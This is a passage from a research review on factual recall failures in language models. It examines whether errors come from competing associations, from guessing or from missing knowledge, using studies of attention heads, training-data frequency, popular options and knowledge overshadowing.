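### Competition with information in the prompt

Competition is easier to demonstrate when at least one of the answers is in the prompt, because researchers can add or remove it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long list in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", repeatedly received new values. The models had to report the latest value for each category. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Accuracy also fell when they kept the prompt's length constant, so length alone was not the cause.

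Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models identical lists and asked for either the first value or the latest one. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. In similar experiments with people, new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than old information disrupts memory of new. The models showed the opposite pattern, which is a further reason not to assume that they share a mechanism with human memory.

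In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the current value was still present inside a model when it answered with an old one. In simple tests of Qwen2.5 7B, 331 of 333 errors were old values of the right variable. In dialogues about changing preferences, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% even when Qwen answered with an old one. When the probe was trained on shuffled labels, this average was at most about 6%.

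Guo and colleagues trace these errors to attention, which uses its own softmax to divide weight among earlier tokens. Old values can together receive more weight than the current value, even if the current value has the highest score. For example, if the current value scores 1 higher than each of eight old values, it gets only about 25% of the weight.

To test the cause, researchers removed the attention heads that favoured old values in Pythia 160M, a very small model. This corrected 38% of the errors in which the model gave an old value, compared with 9% when they removed random heads from the same layers. Weakening the rival answer therefore brought back the correct one, which is the main requirement for showing interference. But both answers were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that facts stored in the weights compete in the same way.

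More recent models also struggle to track changing information. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final state. These errors are weaker evidence of interference, because the models had to work out the answer from a long chain of changes.

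In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) came closer to the case of a stored fact by giving GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, prompts that contradicted facts it had stored. For example, they told it that Google developed the iPhone, then had it complete the sentence "iPhone was developed by". Across 10,000 such prompts, the model repeated the false answer 96% of the time.

Two attention heads did the most to counter the false answer. They lowered the logit for "Google" but barely raised the one for "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of correct answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. So weakening the false answer was often enough to make the models give the correct one.

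A later replication supports the basic result but limits how far it applies. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 answered only about half of the original prompts correctly without the false statement. After they removed the prompts it got wrong and added suitable ones from a second set, the change still raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most important heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%. The competition may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the method may have missed the important ones.

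More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and product names often included the maker, as in "Honda Aviator". GPT-2 could have copied the correct answer from the name instead of recalling it. The intervention worked best on these topics, and on most others false answers still outnumbered correct ones.

Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. The table shows GPT-2's answers to 4,329 of these prompts, all of which it could answer correctly without the false statement.

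| Answer | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer from the prompt | 2,171 | 175 |
| Anything else | 0 | 1,403 |

The change nearly eliminated the false answer, but the model replaced it with some other word more often than with the correct one. Weakening a competing answer therefore does not always restore a fact that the model can recall in another setting. The change was strong and affected every prompt, so it may also have disrupted other processing.

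### Changes that do not involve a rival fact

Some processes lower the probability of a correct answer without favouring a particular rival. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced how GPT-2 small recalls capitals. When the prompt is about France, "France" becomes prominent in the tenth of the model's 12 layers, and "Paris" overtakes it in the eleventh. In the last layer, the probability of both falls sharply.

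Lv and colleagues found that attention heads in the last layer add common tokens such as "and" and "a" to the prediction, while the MLP pushes it towards an average of all tokens, weighted by frequency. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Reversing the effect raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

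This suppression differs from interference because it favours common words instead of another city. It would probably also lower a rival city's probability, so it could make GPT-2 continue with "not" or "a" without changing which city ranks highest. Lv and colleagues found similar suppression in larger models, including Llama 2 7B from 2023, but newer models may behave differently.

In 2025, Anthropic described a different process that affects whether a model answers at all. It studied features, which are patterns inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them so the model can reply. Claude therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers activated the familiarity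 features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

This process can also produce a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Claude apparently did not know a correct answer, but Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, Claude eventually declined to answer.

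The account extends the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that models have internal patterns for recognising entities. It helps explain why a model guesses about a familiar name, but not why it makes one guess rather than another. Claude could have chosen the famous paper because it had stored none of Karpathy's papers, or because the famous one interfered with recalling them. Anthropic's researchers also had to change some features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, so they had probably found only part of the process.

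### Whether the model retrieves the right answer at all

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) provide evidence against a simple account of interference in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat about the same facts in several wordings and selected facts that it got right in one wording and wrong in another. They used the logit lens to follow the correct and wrong answers through the model's 32 layers.

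If the model usually retrieved the correct answer and then replaced it with a competing one, the correct answer should often rank first in a middle layer. The table shows how often the first token of each answer ranked first or in the top five. For each type of fact, the researchers used whichever layer before the output had the highest rate, then averaged these rates over all types.

| Answer followed through the layers | Ranked first | In the top five |
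|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model was right | 78% | 93% |
| Correct answer, when the model was wrong | 31% | 57% |
| Wrong answer that the model gave | 68% | 93% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occur because the model does not retrieve the fact, rather than because it retrieves it and then loses it. With a version of the lens trained to read each layer, correct answers mostly appeared around layer 20, while wrong answers were often visible earlier. In those cases, the model seems to have begun forming an answer before it had finished processing the question.

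The 31% figure may underestimate how often the correct answer led. It comes from a single layer for each type of fact, but the correct answer could lead in layer 18 for one question and layer 22 for another. The logit lens also misses some information. Even when the model was right, the correct answer ranked first only 78% of the time at the best earlier layer.

Interference can also occur without the correct answer ever ranking first. In the linear memory, BMW beats Volvo as soon as the network combines the facts. The top-five figures are a better test of this kind of competition, because a correct answer that loses to one rival should still rank second. In 43% of errors, the correct answer was outside the top five even at the best layer. As with low ranks in the output, a single rival at that layer cannot explain these cases, though competition in an earlier layer might.

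The sample also includes many errors in which the model gave no competing answer. When Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand, only about half named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. For example, when asked for the field of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the model replied that it was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Some of the facts may not have been encoded either, because a fact counted as encoded even if the model only guessed it correctly in one wording. Lucky guesses are more likely on questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in.

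In some cases, the correct answer became prominent around layer 20, but the MLPs in the last layers then lowered its probability and raised that of the wrong answer. This is the pattern to expect if the model retrieves a fact and a competing answer then overrides it. But the general suppression that Lv and colleagues found could produce a similar pattern, especially when the wrong answer begins with a common word such as "not". Jiang and colleagues did not report layer-by-layer results separately for errors that named a wrong entity, so their figures do not show how often competition from another answer was responsible.

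## What the frequency of entities in training data shows

If interference causes many errors, those errors should be most common when the question is strongly associated with the rival answer and only weakly with the correct one. Researchers cannot easily measure the strength of an association inside a model, but they can estimate it by counting how often names appear in training text, separately and together.

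### Four kinds of frequency

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested whether GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could name the owner of the research company Bell Labs. The correct answer in their dataset is Nokia, but GPT-J preferred Google. Four kinds of frequency could affect which answer the model prefers.

| Quantity | In this example | What a high value suggests |
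|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's entity | How often Bell Labs appears | The model has read a lot about the subject |
| Popularity of the correct answer | How often Nokia appears | The model produces this name readily |
| Popularity of the rival | How often Google appears | The model produces this name readily, even when it is wrong |
| Co-occurrence of the question's entity with each answer | Bell Labs appears with Nokia in 1,744 documents and with Google in 5,167 | The model links the two names |

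Only comparisons with the competing answer give direct evidence about interference, because a weak association between Bell Labs and Nokia could cause an error without any competition. The useful comparisons are therefore of Google's popularity with Nokia's, and of the figures 5,167 and 1,744.

These counts are rough. A document can mention Bell Labs and Google without linking them, and Google appears in so many documents that it will co-occur with almost any company. The counts can also miss a relevant association. BMW can become the competing answer even if it rarely appears with the Volvo B58 bus, because "B58" alone may be enough to prompt it.

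### From missing knowledge to competing answers

Early work looked only at the question and the correct answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

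To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, which both versions answered poorly.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that includes many about little-known entities. The models did worse on less popular facts, and giving them relevant text helped considerably. Like Kandpal and colleagues, they treated accuracy as a measure of what a model had memorised. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy on rare facts.

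But errors on rare facts could also be recall failures. The retraining experiment does not rule this out, because it shows that a model does badly without the relevant documents, but not why it fails on a fact that it has read ten times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare knowledge that persist as models get larger, but WikiProfile suggests that the strongest models encode most rare facts and often fail to recall them.

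Kang and Choi studied the wrong answers that GPT-J and three smaller models gave when tested on facts from LAMA, using co-occurrence counts from the Pile, the models' training text. For each fact, the models ranked a fixed list of possible answers. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the question's entity in more documents than the correct answer did. The share was much higher when the correct answer rarely appeared with that entity.

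| Average share of the entity's documents that contain the correct answer | Errors in which the wrong answer co-occurs more |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 72% | 15% |
| 37% | 42% |
| 9% | 70% |
| 1% | 95% |

Kang and Choi conclude that frequent words often override the correct answer, especially for rare facts. However, much of this trend is arithmetic. No other answer can appear in more of the documents about an entity if the correct one appears in all of them, but almost any familiar name will if the correct one appears in only 1%. Overall, in 62% of errors, the wrong answer did not co-occur with the entity more often than the correct one did.

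Choosing the candidate that co-occurs most with the question's entity is usually a good strategy. Kang and Choi got about 60% of the facts right by always doing this, roughly as many as GPT-J. A model that relies on co-occurrence will therefore make some errors, such as answering Google instead of Bell Labs, but still do well overall.

They also trained the models further on 70% of the facts. The models still had more trouble with facts whose two entities had rarely appeared together in pretraining, even though the new training stated those facts directly. So the difficulty was not just that the models had never seen the facts. A strong competing answer could explain this, but so could a weaker initial association between the entity and the correct answer.

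### Learning the words without the fact

Two entities can appear together often in training data without the model learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on invented facts, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria." One version of the training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings.

After training on this version, Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly but only 58% of multiple-choice questions. It also gave the city about the same probability after "is" as after "is not". Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned which words go together. Another version linked the names only indirectly, for example with the statements that Copperton was green and that the capital of Andoria was green. After training on this text, the model answered 99% of the multiple-choice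 questions correctly.

A model may therefore pass an encoding test without having learned the fact. If it has learned only that "Copperton" tends to follow "Andoria", it might still complete the original passage correctly. If it later names a different city, one word association has outweighed another, and the model may never have learned which city is the capital.

### Popular wrong answers

Ni and colleagues studied the wrong answers of six models. They asked the models who directed about 11,000 films, who performed about 2,200 songs and where about 13,300 basketball players were born. They could not see the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia instead. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of language editions with a page on it, and the co-occurrence of two entities by the number of articles that mention both.

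In ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo version), about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the topic. Only 20% to 40% co-occurred with the question's entity more often than the correct answer did. The gap between these two percentages was even larger for the other five models, which were from the Llama and Qwen families.

| Five open models | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
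|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21–72% | 12–36% | 4–13% |
| Wrong answers more popular than the correct one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Wrong answers that co-occur more with the question's entity | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may name a film's producer instead of its director because the producer also appears often with the film. The table suggests that such errors are uncommon. In four of the five open models, the typical wrong director did not appear with the film in any Wikipedia article. In ChatGPT's errors, the typical wrong director was less popular than the correct one, with pages in 5 languages compared with 21.

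These results are evidence against the simplest form of interference, in which the rival answer has a strong, direct link to the entity in the question, but they do not rule out less direct links. For example, a film's title may resemble that of a better-known film by another director, and a count based on the exact film would miss this.

### Popularity, confidence and competing facts

Ni and colleagues also found that, for films and songs, models were more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the question's entity, even after controlling for the popularity of the entity and the answer. The correlation was between 0.14 and 0.46 in the open models. In ChatGPT, it was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero.

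Correct answers still tended to have higher co-occurrence counts than wrong ones given with similar confidence. Adding the count to a model's confidence therefore helped distinguish correct answers from errors, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Ni and colleagues also used all their popularity measures to reduce the average confidence of wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. A standard recalibration method that used only the model's confidence reduced it to 0.305, so most of the reduction did not depend on popularity.

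Another of their results seems to support the idea that facts about the same entity compete. They divided the correct answer's co-occurrence count by the popularity of the question's entity. This ratio is high when the fact is central to what people write about the entity, as a director often is for a film, and low when the fact is one detail among many. Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models were more accurate when the ratio was higher.

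This resembles the fan effect in human memory, where knowing more facts about a person slows recognition of each one. But Ni and colleagues also found that, for a given co-occurrence count and answer popularity, accuracy was usually higher for better-known films, songs and players. If other facts about an entity interfered with recall, accuracy should have been lower for better-known entities. The two results may differ because counts still vary within each group of questions with similar counts, so the more central facts may have had higher counts.

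### What a model that only guesses would do

A model can name popular entities without having stored the correct answer, which is the main problem with all this evidence. Suppose four directors made 100 films between them. Director A made 50, B made 30, C made 15 and D made 5. Suppose also that a model has learned these totals but has not learned who made which film.

If the model always gives its best guess, it names A every time. It gets 50 films right, and all 50 of its errors name a director more popular than the correct one. If it instead samples directors in proportion to their totals, it gets 36.5% right on average:

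$$0.50^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.365$$

In that case, for any two directors A and B, the model is as likely to name A for one of B's films as B for one of A's. Half of its errors therefore name a director more popular than the correct one.

Guessing can therefore produce a share anywhere from half to all, depending on how the model guesses. The shares for films and songs in the open models are close to half, and those for birthplaces are between half and all. Ni and colleagues used greedy decoding, but their models did not always name the same director, perhaps because a title's language or style gives a hint about who made the film.

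The same guessing model would reproduce the trend that Kang and Choi found. All its wrong answers about D's films would name someone more popular, but none of its wrong answers about A's films would. It could also make confident errors if, for example, A had made 90 of the 100 films. The model could then reasonably give A a probability of 90% for every film, and it would be wrong about the other 10.

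Guessing is also consistent with the preference for popular answers being strongest for birthplaces, the topic the models knew least about. Ni and colleagues make a similar point about gaps in knowledge, and they describe their findings as correlational. Cities may also differ from directors in other ways, since a few large cities are the birthplaces of many players.

### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

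A better approach is to change only the competing answers and keep the question and correct answer the same. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each question, measured each answer's popularity by Wikipedia page views, and built several versions of the question with different wrong options. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

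| The three wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% |
| All more popular than the correct answer | 43.8% |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.1% |
| All less popular than the correct answer | 43.3% |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong options, but average accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The last row may also understate the effect of popularity, because the researchers used random options when they could not find enough less popular ones for a question. They do not report how often this happened.

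The main evidence is a correlation of about −0.88 between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, in a version of the test where every wrong option was more popular than the correct one. The design produces most of this correlation, since a model that picked options at random would also show a strong negative correlation. On questions the models had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of errors went to a more popular option, but this is uninformative because every wrong option was more popular.

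The design also favours the proposed correction, which lowers the probability of popular options. The correction raised accuracy from 44% to 76% when all the wrong options were more popular than the correct one, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on that version. With random options, the correction raised accuracy from 42.5% to 49.6%.

To try to rule out missing knowledge, Abdallah and colleagues asked five models 874 questions without options and kept the ones each model answered correctly. When they added three wrong options that were more popular than the right answer, the models got only 52% of these questions right. They do not report accuracy on the same questions with less popular options, so the multiple-choice format itself, rather than the popularity of the options, may have caused many of the errors. Gemma 2 9B chose the right option for 33.5% of the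 questions it had answered correctly without options, almost exactly its score on all 874 questions.

Second, they found that 29% of the errors with more popular options were on questions that the same model answered correctly with less popular ones. Any change of options would change some answers this way, so changes in the opposite direction matter too. In the largest dataset, 14% of answers were wrong with more popular options and right with less popular ones. The reported accuracies imply that the reverse was true of about 21%.

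The results for stronger models are more convincing. On the 874 questions, replacing random wrong options with more popular ones lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models did slightly better with less popular wrong options than with random ones. These models therefore do seem more likely to choose a wrong option when it is popular, but a model that did not know the answer would also be more likely to guess a famous name.

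Another version of the questions replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" and included one very popular wrong option and two unpopular ones. Models chose the popular option 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time. The unpopular options averaged about 27% each, so the preference for the popular one was fairly small.

Even a clear effect in multiple-choice questions would not show that the same thing happens when a model answers freely, because the options put the competing answer into the prompt. A model might choose Google from a list of possible owners of Bell Labs but never produce that answer without the list.

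### A test that could tell guessing from interference

To separate interference from guessing, researchers would need to compare facts that a model encodes equally well but whose competing answers differ in strength. For example, they could choose two groups of films whose directors are equally popular and each appear with their film in, say, 200 documents. Each film's producer would appear with it in 20 documents in the first group and 2,000 in the second. The model would have to be able to complete the original passage with the director's name for every film.

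Suppose the model then names the wrong director for 10% of the first group and 25% of the second. The stronger competing answers would probably explain the extra 15 percentage points, especially if most of the extra errors named the producer. If the model erred only when guessing about facts it did not encode, the two groups should have similar error rates.

The test of whether a model encodes a fact would have to be strict, because a model could name whoever appeared most often with a film without having learned who directed it. Such a model would be right about the group of films where that person was the director and wrong about the group where someone else was. Researchers would also need to check that the model encodes the two groups equally well, because almost any competing answer may displace a fact that barely passes the test.

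None of these studies makes the full comparison.

| Study | Tests whether the model encodes the fact | Compares or varies rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues | No | No |
| Kang and Choi | No | Compares co-occurrence |
| Ni and colleagues | No | Compares popularity and co-occurrence |
| Calderon and colleagues (WikiProfile) | Yes | No |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Partly, for five models | Varies popularity, but supplies the options |

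Calderon and colleagues may already have much of the data needed to test whether, among facts with similar encoding scores, recall fails more often when a rival answer is more strongly linked to the question's entity. Researchers could take the most common wrong answer to each question as the rival and estimate how often it appears with the entity. But questions without errors would then have no rival, so researchers would have to choose rivals in a way that does not depend on the model's errors. Films with famous producers may also differ from other films in ways that the counts miss. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on invented facts and setting the frequencies themselves.

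## Experiments that strengthen or remove the competing association

Counting names in training text cannot show whether errors come from interference or guessing, so researchers have also changed the competing association directly. They have altered the training text, the wording of the question, and the facts included in later training. If errors then become more or less common while the fact stays the same, the association contributed to them.

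Changing the training text can also affect how well the model learns the fact, so an increase in errors does not necessarily mean more recall failures. Changing the question instead avoids this problem because it leaves what the model has stored unchanged, but it may make the question easier or harder in other ways.

### Training on unequal frequencies

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened the competing association by adding more examples of it to the training data. They used statements that share some words and differ in others. For example, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" both start with "Happy", but the second word determines whether the phrase ends in "Year" or "Day". A model that has seen far more statements of the first kind might complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

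In the main experiment, every statement was a random sequence of tokens, so no model could have learned it beforehand or predicted its ending. Each group had one rare statement with its own ending and between 2 and 100 common statements that shared a different ending.

The relative error rate, $R$, compares how often a model gives the common ending where it is wrong with how often it gives it where it is right:

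$$R = \frac{P(\text{common ending} \mid \text{start of a rare statement})}{P(\text{common ending} \mid \text{start of a common statement})}$$

If a model gives the common ending to 90% of the common statements and 45% of the rare ones, $R$ is 0.5. Dividing by the 90% adjusts for how well the model has learned the common ending.

Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio $P$:

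$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the line's slope, and $P_c$ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Every fivefold increase in the ratio raises $R$ by the same amount, so if $R$ rose by 0.1 between 2:1 and 10:1, it would rise by another 0.1 between 10:1 and 50:1. The line has to flatten eventually, since a model is unlikely to give the common ending more often where it is wrong than where it is right.

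$R$ also rose with the logarithm of model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and with the logarithm of how many times longer the whole prompt was than the words that distinguish the rare statement. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. The lines fitted to the random statements predicted these models' error rates with an average error of 8% of the actual rate.

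The effect of size may not carry over to ordinary facts. In WikiProfile, the largest Gemma 3 model recalled a much larger share of the facts it had stored than the smallest did, whereas more overshadowing in larger models might be expected to reduce that share.

### Whether the models learned the rare statements

Each group contained one rare statement whatever the ratio, so the models were trained on it as often at 100:1 as at 2:1. The rise in errors therefore cannot come from fewer chances to learn the rare statement. This is close to the comparison missing from the studies of real training data.

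But $R$ counts only how often the common ending appears in the wrong place, not whether the model had learned the rare statement. A model that had learned only the proportions and sampled its answers accordingly would produce a similar trend, giving the common ending to 67% of the rare statements at 2:1 and 99% at 100:1.

One of the tasks in ordinary English shows this problem. The training data gives "Dubai" as the location of five unrelated events and "Istanbul" as the location of a sixth. Dubai is a reasonable guess for a model that has not learned where the sixth event took place.

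The test also uses the opening of the training statement, much like WikiProfile's encoding test, so a model that fails it may not have encoded the fact at all. The experiment may therefore show that a strong competing association keeps a model from learning a fact, rather than from recalling it. Adding a group with no common statements would show how well the models learn a rare statement when nothing competes with it.

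### Subtracting the common answer

Zhang and colleagues also developed a decoding method, CoDA, and its results suggest that the models had learned something about many of the rare statements. CoDA hides one word of the question at a time to find a word that the model seems to be ignoring. It then scores each plausible next token $y$ by how much that word raises its probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question with the word hidden})$$

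For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. Suppose Bengio's probability is 0.40 with the word "African" visible and 0.50 with it hidden, while an African researcher's probability is 0.10 with the word visible and 0.01 with it hidden. The word multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.8 and the African researcher's by 10, so CoDA picks the African researcher. CoDA ignores tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability, because otherwise a very unlikely name could win.

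The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with greedy decoding and with CoDA.

| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat, greedy | Llama 2 7B Chat, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |

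The gain on random statements is the most informative because a model cannot guess a random ending. In about a quarter of cases, the model must therefore have learned at least that the distinguishing words made the right ending more likely. Greedy decoding missed these endings because another ending ranked higher.

The other two tests provide less evidence about stored facts, because the right answer depends on the prompt. In NQ-Swap, the model gets a passage in which a different name replaces the real answer, and in MemoTrap, it has to end a famous proverb with an unusual word.

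CoDA made little difference on ordinary questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy went from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions. If overshadowing hid many stored answers to these questions, a method built to counter it should have helped more. But CoDA may miss many cases, because it looks for a single ignored word and the competing association may depend on several.

### Checking the facts first

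Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked separately whether a model had the facts it needed. They built ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions that each ask which of two scientists fits a description. Most of the description fits both, but one fact rules out one of them. In a simple example, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of special relativity may make a model more likely to choose Einstein.

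To make the questions, Hu and colleagues took scientists' profiles from Wikipedia, removed the names, and looked for very similar pairs. Gemini then wrote the descriptions. The researchers also asked two direct questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong scientist when it answered both direct questions correctly and when it did not.

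| Model | Thinking | All questions | Both direct answers right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
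| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

Depending on the model, between 36% and 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both direct questions correctly. Lucky guesses on the direct questions may explain some of these errors but are unlikely to explain all of them. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

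The models could compare two scientists when the prompt included both profiles. The highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight settings had no errors. The models therefore had trouble retrieving the deciding fact while answering the longer question. A competing association could cause that, but the fact may also be harder to retrieve when the question does not ask for it directly. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, which fits both explanations.

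In all eight settings, models had lower error rates when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is not what a simple account of interference predicts. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of questions, but in only 45% to 57% of errors. One likely reason is that the deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and models know more about famous people. Hu and colleagues suggest that models choose the wrong scientist because of specific links, such as the one between a scientist and an award, but they could not measure how often those links appeared in the models' training data.

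### A formula for competing associations

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, developed this idea into a formula. They call an association that a question can activate a latent key. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over the keys $k$:

$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_k P(k \mid q)\, P(y \mid q, k)$$

Suppose that only two keys matter. One, $k_r$, leads almost always to the right answer, $y_r$, and the other, $k_w$, leads almost always to the rival, $y_w$. The odds between the two answers are then the odds between the keys, and Bayes' rule splits those into two parts:

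$$\frac{P(y_r \mid q)}{P(y_w \mid q)} \approx \frac{P(k_r \mid q)}{P(k_w \mid q)} = \frac{P(k_r)}{P(k_w)} \times \frac{P(q \mid k_r)}{P(q \mid k_w)}$$

The first part, the prior odds, is how common each association is in general. The second is how strongly the question points to each one. Tong and colleagues also assume that both parts follow the frequencies in the training data and that any other text in the prompt favours neither key. Neither assumption follows from Bayes' rule, and the first needs experimental support.

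For example, suppose the association behind the rival answer is eight times as common as the one behind the right answer, so the prior odds for the right answer are 1:8. If the question favours the right answer by 4:1, the combined odds are 1:2, which gives the right answer a probability of 1/3. Greedy decoding therefore produces the rival, even though the question favours the right answer.

The evidence of 4:1 could come from two phrases, one favouring the right answer by 16:1 and the other favouring the rival by 4:1. If the phrases act independently, the formula predicts the effect of removing them.

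| Phrases left in the question | Evidence for the right answer | Final odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4:1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| Only the one that favours the right answer | 16:1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Only the one that favours the rival | 1:4 | 1:32 | 3% |
| Neither | 1:1 | 1:8 | 11% |

### Changing how often an association appears

To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues trained three small models further on 50 pairs of invented people. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. The number of these that linked the person to a particular institution rose in steps from 2 to 28, and the rest were neutral. The researchers linked one institution more often to the right candidate and another more often to the rival.

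The test questions came with short biographies of both candidates, which mentioned the same institution, so the institution was no help in choosing between them. The researchers measured how much more the models favoured the rival when the shared institution was the one they had seen more often with the rival during training. For each model, they fitted a line to this difference against how unequal the training was. The slope is the change in the difference from equal to most unequal training, in average log-probability per token of the name.

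| Model | Slope | Change in relative probability, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.531 | × 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.221 | × 1.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.054 | × 1.06 |

The slope was positive in all three runs of every model. Because each person appeared equally often, popularity cannot explain the result, so the models must have learned the link between person and institution. The effect was small in Llama, even though the strongest association appeared 14 times as often as the weakest. The experiment measured preference rather than errors. The models also did not have to recall the facts, because the biographies supplied them.

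### Removing a phrase from the question

In a further experiment, Tong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,084 ScientistQA questions. Separate tests indicated that the model already knew the deciding facts, but it got 461 of the questions wrong. The researchers removed phrases by replacing the phrases' input vectors with an average vector, which leaves the rest of the question in place. In one error, the model preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking, but removing "received an honorary doctorate" reversed the preference.

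They then selected 91 errors in which one phrase favoured the rival answer and another favoured the right one. The model answered each question ten times under each condition. As a control, they removed other phrases of the same length.

| Phrase removed | Right answers | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one that favours the rival | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Control for that phrase | 38.0% | 60.1% |
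| The one that favours the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Control for that phrase | 32.5% | 65.9% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Control for both | 27.7% | 70.4% |

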